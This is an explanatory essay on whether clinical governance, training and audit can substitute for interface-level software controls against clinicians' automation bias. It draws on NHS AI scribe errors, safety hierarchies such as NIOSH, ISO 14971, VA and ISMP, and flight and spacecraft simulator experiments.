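# Can clinical governance and training replace interface controls against automation bias?

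## Automation bias and the two ways of controlling it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other available information. Psychologists studied it in aviation in the 1990s, when pilots already used flight computers that were nearly always right. Clinicians now use software that reads scans, scores risks, warns about prescriptions and drafts notes. They sometimes accept a wrong output that they could have caught by checking the scan, the chart or the patient in front of them.

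Health services can respond through clinical governance, the arrangements that make a health organisation accountable for the safety and quality of care: policies, training, audit, incident review and named responsibility. They can also ask for interface-level controls, which are software features that change what clinicians see, when they see it, or what they must do before going on. A hospital runs its own governance but usually buys its software from someone else, which is one reason it turns to training and policy first. It is disputed whether those measures can replace a safer product.

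### From the screen to the patient

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to an AI-generated summary in his medical record. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document, which a human reviewer must check before filing. Annie's summary left out the tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The reviewer filed it, and the screening invitation apparently followed from the diabetes entry. The day after he received the invitation, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned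 the diagnosis.

If the reviewer had found the summary plausible and filed it without opening the hospital's letter, that would have been a commission error, which means acting on automated advice that is wrong. If the practice had then failed to follow up the tonsillitis because the summary did not mention it, that would have been an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, allows for two routes to a commission error. People may follow the automated advice without looking at anything else, or they may look, find a contradiction and follow the advice anyway. The remedy depends on the route, because a prompt to open the letter may help a reviewer who never looked but does little for one who read the letter and still believed the summary.

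Complacency is the habit, built up over many cases, of checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, a reviewer who has filed four hundred good summaries opens fewer of the letters being summarised. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Making a product more reliable can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

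An NHS representative gave Nolan a different account of the London case. The reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version by accident. On that account, there was no automation bias, because the reviewer distrusted the output, yet the error still reached the patient despite the required human review. Training in scepticism would have taught the reviewer nothing new, but software that set aside the uncorrected draft once editing began might have prevented the slip.

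Other errors fit the usual pattern better. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes errors by ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected the cases. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", which led the patient to believe the test had found nerve damage when it had not. Another summary omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. The notes were fluent and had no obvious errors, and it was often patients who noticed the mistakes.

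Automated aids also prevent errors, so distrusting all their advice would not solve the problem. Skitka gave 40 of 80 students an automated aid in a simulated flying task with 100 events. The aid failed to flag six events and gave wrong directions on six others, and the students knew that their gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, against 0.18 for students without it, and made 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six. They still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both effects in a clinical task, where correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. The aim is therefore calibrated reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

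### The two families of control

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* includes most of the governance controls. It tells organisations to train staff, ensure that users review and approve outputs before any further action, audit clinical documentation and review incidents. New guidance in April 2026 again urged organisations to train staff and put policies in place, as Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported. In the United States, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) adds that a hospital should define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs, and compare the tool's performance with the vendor's figures.

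Clinical governance and training are mostly administrative controls, safeguards that work only if people follow them. Training and sign-off rules affect the current case, while audit and incident review find errors after someone has accepted them and so protect later patients.

The NHS's report on healthcare workers' confidence in AI puts heavy weight on training. Health Education England, then responsible for training the NHS workforce, drew on interviews for the report and last reviewed its web pages in April 2023. The report names automation bias as a source of clinical error. Its main recommendation is to educate healthcare professionals in all roles and at every career point, so that they can judge how much confidence an AI output deserves. It also lists wider efforts that could help, including liability guidance, monitoring, safety reporting, and further research on how best to present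 AI outputs to clinicians. The main recommendation treats misplaced confidence largely as a lack of knowledge, but interviews cannot establish whether education changes what clinicians do in practice.

Interface controls are easiest to picture in a single case. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes with colleagues an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Software could handle that flag in several ways:

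- Delayed display keeps the flag hidden until the endocrinologist has entered a reading.
- A confidence signal shows how certain the tool is, or how often it errs in patients like this one. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, wants such a signal on reassuring outputs too: the estimated rate of missed cases for the patient's own subgroup.
- A withheld output means that the tool gives no verdict when it is unsure. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI system that sends uncertain scans to manual review.
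- A required reason makes the clinician write down why he or she accepted or overrode the flag.
- A hard stop is a forcing function, a feature that blocks the next step until the user has taken a required action, in a form that the user cannot dismiss without meeting a condition. The software might refuse a biopsy order until the endocrinologist has opened the previous scan.

Not all of these are engineered controls in the strict sense, meaning safeguards that work without anyone having to remember them. A hard stop is one, but a confidence signal, though built into the software, works only if someone reads it. Requiring reasons can even do harm if the requirement applies to only one choice. In the thyroid case, overriding the tool requires documentation and justification, but accepting its output does not. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment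 in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

### One rule, on paper or in software

The same rule can be applied through governance and training or built into the interface. For example, clinicians may be required to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's output, then record whether their opinion has changed. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, a section of the confidence report, attributes this suggestion to its interviewees. Users who see a plausible output early may stop looking for contrary evidence and may never fully form their own opinion. A clinician who has already recorded an opinion notices at once if the output conflicts with it.

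A radiology department could adopt a written policy that radiologists record their own reading before looking at the AI's marks. It would teach the rule at induction and audit a sample of reports, but the marks would still be one click away. A radiologist who is forty scans behind could look at the marks first, and an auditor couldn't tell from the finished report. The department could instead buy a viewer that hides the marks until the radiologist saves a reading, so that nobody has to remember the rule. But the viewer enforces only the order of the two steps. A radiologist could save "normal" on every scan to release the marks, and the department would have to audit first readings to find out.

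Either version has drawbacks. Interviewees wanted the recording to be as automatic as possible so that it would not distract from the clinical decision, and Health Education England warns that showing the output late can make clinicians more likely to reject it wrongly. Trials of the timing of advice have to measure both effects. Governance arrangements can also secure independent judgement without changing the AI product or relying on one person's vigilance. In NHS breast screening, two readers work in isolation, and a defined process settles their disagreements.

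### What "substitute" would have to mean

A compensatory control is a measure outside the product that makes up for a safeguard the product lacks. A governance measure counts as a substitute for an interface control only if patients come to no more harm with it alone than with the interface control, across the same cases and for as long as the software stays in use.

To illustrate the test, suppose an AI tool gives outputs in 10,000 cases and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. Clinicians accept 300 (60%) of the wrong outputs and reject 190 (2%) of the 9,500 correct ones. Training then cuts the acceptance of wrong outputs to 45%. In one version of the example that is its only effect, and in another it also makes clinicians distrust the tool, so they reject 4% of correct outputs. The alternative to training is an interface control that withholds the 1,000 most doubtful outputs, 200 of them wrong,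 and leaves clinicians' acceptance and rejection rates at the original 60% and 2%.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Cases with no AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 300 | 190 | 0 |
| Training, no added distrust | 225 | 190 | 0 |
| Training with added distrust | 225 | 380 | 0 |
| Doubtful outputs withheld | 180 | 174 | 1,000 |

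Training with added distrust prevents 75 accepted errors and adds 190 wrongful rejections. It does more good than harm only if an accepted error is, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. The relative harm depends on the task. Rejecting a correct scribe summary may mean a few minutes of typing, while a patient whose correct cancer flag is rejected may lose a year. The balance also depends on how good the tool is. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported an argument that adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task.

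Withholding looks better than either kind of training. To match the 180 accepted errors under withholding, a course would have to bring acceptance down to 36%. But withholding also leaves clinicians to decide 1,000 cases without help. If they get more than 45 of those wrong, it loses its advantage over training that adds no distrust, ignoring the small difference in rejections.

Comparing the two families therefore requires measuring, or at least assuming, not only the acceptance rate but also how harmful each kind of mistake is, what clinicians do after they reject an output, and how well they perform without one. Both sides also need the same mix of cases and the same rate of wrong outputs. Equal error counts can differ in severity, since 225 errors are worse if they include the lethal ones. A training effect measured a week after the course may not hold a year later.

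### The answers people give

Some people put training first. Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored article by Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, calls training the missing safeguard. UK regulators do not treat scribes that only transcribe, summarise and draft documentation as medical devices, so the main check is a clinician reading carefully. Cooper says that almost nobody has been trained to do that. Cooper declares the commercial interest, and the argument is narrower than the headline. Cooper writes that "suppliers alone cannot fix" the risk, which means that training is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Training still has a strong practical case, because a hospital that cannot rewrite a vendor's product can start a course next month.

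Others hold that design must come first. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, regard vigilance as unreliable and propose design strategies to support it. Toro-Tobon objects that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, argue that such oversight is often symbolic. A legal expert in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared it to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Safety engineers also generally rank built-in safeguards above training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Read strictly,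 that rules out eliminating the bias but not reducing it, as in the fall from 60% to 45% in the invented example.

A third view is that the answer depends on the particular measure and setting. Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, and they list remedies of both kinds. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found the same mixture: 24 studies proposed explanations of the AI's reasoning, 14 better training, 11 ways to contest or override an output, and six governance frameworks. These counts show which remedies researchers favour but don't measure how well they work.

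Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* offers a more usable version of this view. It summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. A course can provide knowledge of the system, but time depends on staffing and workload. Authority depends on policy and on how managers treat a doctor who overrides the tool. The ability to intervene depends partly on whether the manufacturer built a way to do it.

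## Why safety engineering ranks design above training

Safety engineers start from the hierarchy of controls, which other industries have used for decades to protect workers. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, describes the version drawn up by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which ranks five levels of control from most to least preferred. NIOSH had chemicals and machinery in mind, so the AI examples below are analogies in which the hazard is a wrong output.

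- Elimination removes the hazard. A factory stops using a toxic chemical, or a hospital decides not to use AI for a particular task.
- Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer. A printer changes from solvent-based to plant-based inks. A GP practice replaces a tool that summarises hospital letters with one that highlights passages in the letters themselves.
- Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people. Ventilation draws off fumes, and software can withhold outputs that it rates as doubtful.
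- Administrative controls, which include most of clinical governance, change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks.
- Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, protects only someone who wears it correctly. It has no close counterpart in AI.

The top three levels come first because they work "without significant human interaction". The lower two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors, and they fail whenever someone forgets or stops paying attention. Suppose a policy requires clinicians to open the original scan before accepting an AI output, and they remember 98% of the time. Over 10,000 cases they will forget 200 times, which software would prevent by opening the scan automatically.

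The tiredness and competing tasks that lead clinicians to miss a wrong output also make them less likely to remember their training on this risk. Engineers call this a common cause failure, meaning that one cause disables two safeguards at once.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a US guide to investigating incidents, also argues that retraining only the person who made an error leaves colleagues exposed. If a well-trained and well-meaning professional makes an error in ordinary working conditions, something in those conditions made the error easier, and colleagues can make it too. Training everyone helps for a while, but staff leave and memories of the incident fade.

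According to the CDC, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original design, need little action from users, resist tampering and do not make the work harder. A control built into equipment can still fail some of these criteria. The radiology viewer that hides the AI's marks until the radiologist saves a reading does not fully resist tampering, because the radiologist can reveal the marks by hastily saving "normal". A software flaw can also affect more patients than one clinician's forgetfulness, because it recurs for every user.

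The factory analogy fits AI imperfectly, because workers lose nothing when ventilation removes fumes, whereas a clinician who never sees an AI tool's outputs loses the correct ones along with the wrong ones. Software cannot withhold only the wrong outputs, because a tool that could identify them all could avoid producing them. Elimination is therefore not necessarily the best choice for AI, even though it ranks first on the list.

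### The order for medical devices

ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, has a similar order for manufacturers. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body, explains its three options:

1. Inherently safe design means that the hazardous situation cannot occur. For example, a manufacturer designs a single-use device so that nobody can reuse it.
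2. Protective measures lower the chance of harm or its severity. They include covers, barriers and alarms.
3. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, through warnings, contraindications and instructions. Training belongs here, as a means of providing the information.

A manufacturer moves down the list only when the option above is impossible or does not reduce the risk enough. For example, an AI summary gave a healthy London patient a false diabetes diagnosis. A safer design would let the tool list only diagnoses that appear in the hospital's letter. The tool could not then have invented the diabetes, though it could still have left out the tonsillitis. A protective measure would compare the finished summary with the letter and block filing if they disagreed. Telling and training reviewers to check every summary is information for safety.

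The first option, removing the hazard through design, is often impossible for AI. A manufacturer can cover a live wire, but it cannot guarantee that a model will never misread a scan. For most diagnostic tools, the practical choice is therefore between protective measures and information. The boundary between these two is not always clear, because an alarm counts as a protective measure but works only if someone responds to it.

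The manufacturer must then verify that each measure works, estimate the remaining risk again and check that the measures have not created new risks, such as a hard stop delaying urgent treatment. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the choices are to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

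In this order of priority, training supplements design rather than replacing it. But the order applies to the manufacturer, even if the law also gives duties to others. Hospitals therefore need a ranking of the measures they can take themselves.

### The Veterans Affairs action hierarchy

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system, produced such a ranking in 2001, modelled on the NIOSH hierarchy. Hospital teams use it after an incident to choose what to change. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *NCPS Root Cause Analysis Tools* classifies actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* repeats the list almost word for word, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement added examples and a category for simulation-based training.

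None of these lists mentions AI, so placing AI measures in them takes some judgement. A reasonable placement looks like this:

| Measure against automation bias | Tier | Category in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop until the clinician opens the previous scan | Stronger | Forcing function |
| Usability tests with clinicians before buying the tool | Stronger | New device with usability testing |
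| Executives who take part in safety reviews and fund staff and equipment | Stronger | Leadership involvement |
| Redesigned display of the AI output | Intermediate | Software change |
| Fewer scans per radiologist | Intermediate | Lower workload |
| Two clinicians who each read the scan alone | Intermediate | Redundancy |
| Repeated simulation with wrong AI outputs, with observation | Intermediate | Simulation training |
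| A colleague who checks the accepted output | Weaker | Double check |
| On-screen notice that the AI can be wrong | Weaker | Warning |
| Policy that clinicians must review every output | Weaker | Policy |
| Course on automation bias | Weaker | Training |

Interface controls and governance measures both appear in all three tiers. An on-screen warning is in the same tier as an ordinary training course, and visible involvement by hospital leaders is in the same tier as forcing functions. A hospital that lowers workloads to counter automation bias is using a higher-ranked measure than a vendor that adds a caution label.

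The Institute for Healthcare Improvement explains the tiers by how much each action relies on people remembering to do a task correctly. This explanation fits forcing functions and training well, but not leadership, which depends heavily on what people do. Judging by the institute's examples, leadership seems to rank so high because leaders can buy equipment and balance staffing against workload, which changes the conditions for everyone else.

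In the examples, it is an intermediate action for two nurses to calculate a high-risk dose independently, and a weaker one for one nurse to review another's calculation. The reviewer has already seen an answer, like a clinician who reads the AI's output before looking at the scan. The rule that clinicians record their own opinion first therefore moves human review closer to independent calculation.

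Warnings are harder to rank. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement lists caution labels and audible alarms as weaker measures, but computer alerts about drug interactions as an intermediate software change. *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation*, a systematic review, treats an on-screen overdose warning as an engineering control. A confidence signal on an AI output could fall into any of these categories, and ranking it is of little use without knowing whether clinicians can ignore it and how often it appears.

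### Why education should never stand alone

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors, stated its view in the title *Education is “predictably disappointing” and should never be relied upon alone* (2020). NursingCenter (2020) summarised the reasons for nurses. Risky habits usually develop because clinicians work around a faulty system, and rarely because they lack knowledge. Education tries to make people more reliable but leaves the system unchanged, and it needs constant repetition because staff and students come and go.

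In January 2026, ISMP added in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness* that knowledge and skills fade when people seldom use them. This is a particular problem with good AI tools because their errors are rare. A clinician who sees 100 outputs a week from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time will see about one wrong output a week, and may not find out which one it was.

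Education suits some problems. For example, a doctor who does not know that a tool performs poorly on children can learn this in a minute and act on it. But a doctor who already knows this and forgets to check the patient's age needs a prompt at the right moment, or software that does not run the tool on children.

ISMP sorts measures by leverage, meaning how much they reduce risk. It rates forcing functions, barriers and automation as high leverage; standard protocols, independent double checks, warnings and checklists as medium; and policies, education and reminders to be careful as low. ISMP thus ranks warnings and double checks above training, while the VA puts all three in its bottom tier.

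ISMP recommends combining low-leverage measures such as staff education with forcing functions and fail-safes at several points in the process. With the invented AI tool from the earlier comparison, withholding the most doubtful outputs left 300 wrong ones on screen, and clinicians accepted 60% of them, or 180. If training also cut acceptance to 45%, they would accept 135, fewer than with either measure alone. That figure may be too optimistic. The tool rated the remaining wrong outputs as reliable, so they may look more convincing than the ones used in training.

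Layers also depend on each other. ISMP warns that alerts and checklists can become a burden without governance, because staff start to ignore alerts that appear too often. To keep this kind of interface control working, an organization needs a governance process for reviewing alerts and removing the useless ones.

ISMP ranks automation as a high-leverage safety measure because it makes practice more consistent and leaves less room for human error. That reasoning suits a barcode scanner that matches a drug to a patient by a fixed rule better than it suits software that produces fluent, plausible and occasionally wrong text. It would make introducing an AI tool a strong safety measure in itself, even though automation bias arises only because people rely on such tools.

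### Does the ranking fit healthcare?

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, examined which risk controls clinical teams choose when they try to prevent harm. Teams in four NHS hospitals had training in methods from hazardous industries and looked for hazards before an incident occurred. Two teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. They planned 42 risk controls. Using the NIOSH hierarchy, the researchers classified one as a substitution, six as engineering controls and 35 as administrative controls.

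Only three of the 35 administrative controls were training. The others included a trolley that kept sepsis equipment within reach, less noise during important tasks, more senior nursing support and standard risk assessments. The VA hierarchy would rank several of these higher, since it counts standard processes as stronger and fewer distractions as intermediate. The teams' choices therefore look less weak under that ranking.

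Liberati and colleagues made three objections to using the hierarchy in healthcare. First, its categories are too coarse. A lecture and an immersive team simulation are both training, but nobody should expect them to have the same effect. Second, the hierarchy ignores the fit between a measure and the hazard. If people lack knowledge of a procedure, training may work better than an engineering control. Third, it leaves out what happens after someone chooses a measure, such as whether managers support it and respected clinicians accept it. They concluded that applying the hierarchy directly "lacks validity and usefulness" and that an unranked list of options might serve hospitals better.

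The study did not measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm, so it cannot show that the supposedly weak controls worked. The objections rest mainly on argument and other research. Still, the objection about fit is convincing for automation bias, because the remedy depends on whether clinicians never looked at the evidence or looked and still believed the AI. The strength of a hard stop therefore depends on which of those failures it is meant to prevent.

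Fit does not always favour training, though. Where clinicians know the rule but lose track of it under pressure, the argument from fit and the hierarchy both support changing the software or the workload. Unlike Liberati and colleagues, Wood and Wiegmann (2020) kept a ranking in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, but proposed ordering actions by how far each one changes the system.

### How much evidence supports the order

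The bodies that publish these rankings mostly justify them by principle and experience. The VA National Center for Patient Safety defines stronger actions as those "viewed as" more likely to succeed. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement cites safety engineering principles that safety-critical industries have used for more than 50 years. The VA developed its list from NIOSH's, and AHRQ and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed theirs from the VA's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent.

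In *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations*, Lan, Weatherby and colleagues (2025) describe how a Toronto hospital group applied such a ranking to its reviews of serious incidents. Reviewers got a standard template, at least 30 minutes to develop recommendations, and teaching on the hierarchy. The share of recommendations aimed at the system rather than individual behaviour rose from 16% to 30% over 16 months. Preventable harm also fell across the organisation, but Lan and colleagues could not attribute the fall to this project because other safety projects were running at the same time. They also doubted that staff had classified the recommendations consistently.

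The project shows that hospitals can learn to propose higher-ranked measures, but not that those measures protect patients better, because it judged success by the hierarchy itself. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a comparison of incident investigations in mental healthcare, is circular in the same way, since it uses the hierarchy to rate how effective the recommendations are. The hierarchy has also become part of professional training. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a national course for NHS patient safety specialists, completed by 483 people, that encouraged them to judge safety measures by the hierarchy.

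Better evidence about the low rank of education comes from a different problem, reducing care that brings patients little benefit. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a meta-analysis, found that educating clinicians cut such care by 10% in relative terms, with low certainty. Education combined with audit and feedback, in which clinicians receive data on their own practice, cut it by 23%, with moderate certainty.

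These results support ISMP's warning about education alone. They are also a reason not to dismiss governance, because training and audit are both administrative controls and together had a larger estimated effect. But ordering an unnecessary test is often a habit that a doctor can review at leisure, whereas accepting a wrong AI output may take a few seconds. The pooled comparison also did not test education against a redesigned product. The top of the ranking has had much less testing in clinical software than its prominence suggests, except in prescribing, where researchers have measured how hard stops affect orders.

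Even if the ranking of effects is correct, a hospital may not be able to carry out the stronger actions. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) tracked 148 corrective actions arising from 67 safety events at a US academic hospital. About 57% of the actions were weak and 10% were strong. Staff completed 98% of the weak actions but only 73% of the strong ones. By contrast, Hughes found in 2006 that VA hospitals were more likely to implement stronger actions, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy.

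On the 2024 figures, a strong action needs to prevent only about a third more harm than a weak one to be the better choice on average, leaving cost and delay aside. With AI, it might need a much larger advantage, because the hospital often depends on a vendor to change the product. If vendors made the requested change only one time in five, the change would have to be nearly five times as effective as the course that the hospital could run itself. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) accepts weaker actions as temporary measures until stronger ones are in place, and tells teams to find at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause they identify.

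## Laboratory experiments on training, warnings, accountability and teamwork

The safety rankings place warnings, rules and courses near the bottom largely on principle. Psychologists have tested the same remedies in simulators, where they know when an automated aid is wrong and can count how many people follow it. Most of the experiments described here come from Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues in the United States, who used simulated flight, or from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which used a simulated spacecraft.

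### Knowing that the aid can fail

In the first study in Skitka's NASA report, students with an automated aid often missed the events it failed to flag and followed most of its wrong directions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Ignorance does not explain these errors, because Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map, on the same screen, were always right. The students relied on the aid too heavily, yet in a questionnaire after the session they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Their estimate may have been higher during the task, before they had noticed some of its mistakes, but they had already been told it was imperfect.

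This result casts some doubt on Health Education England's main recommendation, which is to teach staff how much confidence an AI output deserves. The students knew roughly how much to trust the aid and still followed it when a gauge a few centimetres away gave a conflicting reading.

On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students who had it averaged 83.03 correct responses, against 71.85 for those without it. This gain more than made up for the errors the aid caused. But students with the aid rated the tasks as equally difficult and did no better at the continuous steering task, so the aid apparently did not free attention that they could have used to check it.

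### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka's second study tested three remedies at once on 144 students, who flew the same simulator in 48 solo crews and 48 two-person crews. The aid again failed to flag six events and gave six wrong directions.

The training came in three versions. One group was told that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map. A second group was told that they must check every direction. A third group was also told that they must check, and was taught about automation bias: that people tend to rely too much on such aids, that this leads to errors of omission and commission, and that monitoring the instruments prevents these errors. Half the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every direction.

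| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students can check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, with automation bias explained | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a statistically significant difference, lowering the share of wrong directions that students followed from 64% to 43%. The order to check had no reliable effect by itself, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. None of the measures changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

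The full report shows that training reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors. The abstract of the journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gives the same result, though short accounts of the research do not all agree on which kind of error fell. The same improvement can't be assumed for professional pilots, because Skitka says only that automation bias persisted in NASA's parallel simulation with pilots. All of those pilots flew in pairs, so the simulation could not show whether a second pilot helped.

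The difference between the two kinds of error probably arises because only one comes with a cue. A wrong direction appears at a definite moment, and a student who remembers the training can check the gauge before following it. When the aid gives no prompt, nothing reminds the student to look, so the student has to keep watching the gauges while steering. Similarly, a course for radiologists might make them more careful with the marks an AI tool puts on a scan without making them search the unmarked areas any harder.

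For hospitals, the more worrying result is that telling people to check did not work. A hospital that reduces NHS England's guidance on reviewing scribe outputs to a one-line policy gives staff roughly the same instruction that Skitka's second group received. Explaining why people fail to check helped more than telling them to check, but the group that heard the explanation still followed more than two of the six wrong directions.

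The study also compared training with an interface feature, and training worked better. But the feature was weak. The word "Verify" appeared with every direction, right or wrong, so it didn't show which ones needed attention, and students could ignore it. Skitka did not test a control that withheld doubtful directions or blocked a response until the student had looked at the gauge.

Pairs made as many errors of each kind as students working alone. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication exercises, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for noticing problems. Skitka had expected that a second person might help, but also cited earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. In one of those earlier experiments, people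 in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watching task as people working alone.

The simulator result counts against relying on a colleague who looks at the same screen and has seen the same advice. It has little bearing on NHS breast screening, where the two readers work in isolation, because the pairs in the simulator never formed separate opinions that could conflict.

The study could also have missed small benefits, because crews varied widely in how many wrong directions they followed, with a standard deviation of almost two. With 48 crews on each side of the comparison, it could easily have missed the benefit of a second person or a prompt that prevented, on average, half an error out of six.

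### Practising with an aid that fails

The Berlin experiments tested whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The researchers could see from the clicks what each person had opened before accepting the advice. Participants also did two smaller tasks throughout, which divided their attention.

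Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and analysed data from 23. All the students were warned that the diagnostic aid might fail and told to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them about these failures. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

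At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. At the second, the first group's rate fell to 22%, apparently because those students had by then experienced a failure too. The other group's rate stayed at 18%.

Participants thus seem to have learned from a single failure what they had not learned from the warning. The failure harmed no one because it happened in a simulator. When a radiologist misses a tumour because the AI tool did not mark it, the patient is harmed, and the radiologist may not hear about it until a year later, if ever. This is a good argument for letting clinicians experience such failures in training first.

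Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the instruments more often during quiet periods, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 in the other group, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

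Bahner and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which the aid gave some false diagnoses during training but never missed an alarm. Participants who had experienced the false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. The two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function that failed and keep trusting the aid's other functions.

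This is partly desirable, because a tool may be good at one function and poor at another, but it makes training more laborious. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every automated function and the ways in which each can fail. An ambient scribe can drop a word, invent a diagnosis or leave out an instruction, and practice at catching one of these errors may not carry over to the others. A software update may also introduce failures that nobody has practised catching.

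A larger experiment measured how an early failure of the aid affected commission errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 engineering students an aid that eventually made a wrong diagnosis. For half of them, it had also made one at the very start of the working session. Of the students who had seen no earlier failure, 20.4% followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 4.5% of those who had. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had reported on the same 88 students two years earlier, so the two papers count as one experiment.

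The overall figures do not show a possible weakness. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before the final failure, and the other half saw 20.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wore off, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of session length. They emphasise how thoroughly students checked the aid, which suggests a lasting effect. In the long sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the information needed to check each diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others, and the difference did not shrink over two hours. Their stated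 trust in the aid gradually recovered, but their checking did not decline with it. Still, this gives hospitals little evidence about errors over any period longer than an afternoon.

In the Berlin results, practice with a failing aid worked better than a spoken warning. This supports the Veterans Affairs hierarchy's ranking of repeated simulation above an ordinary course. A hospital that uses training against automation bias should therefore probably spend more of the time on cases with wrong AI outputs and less on slides.

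### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

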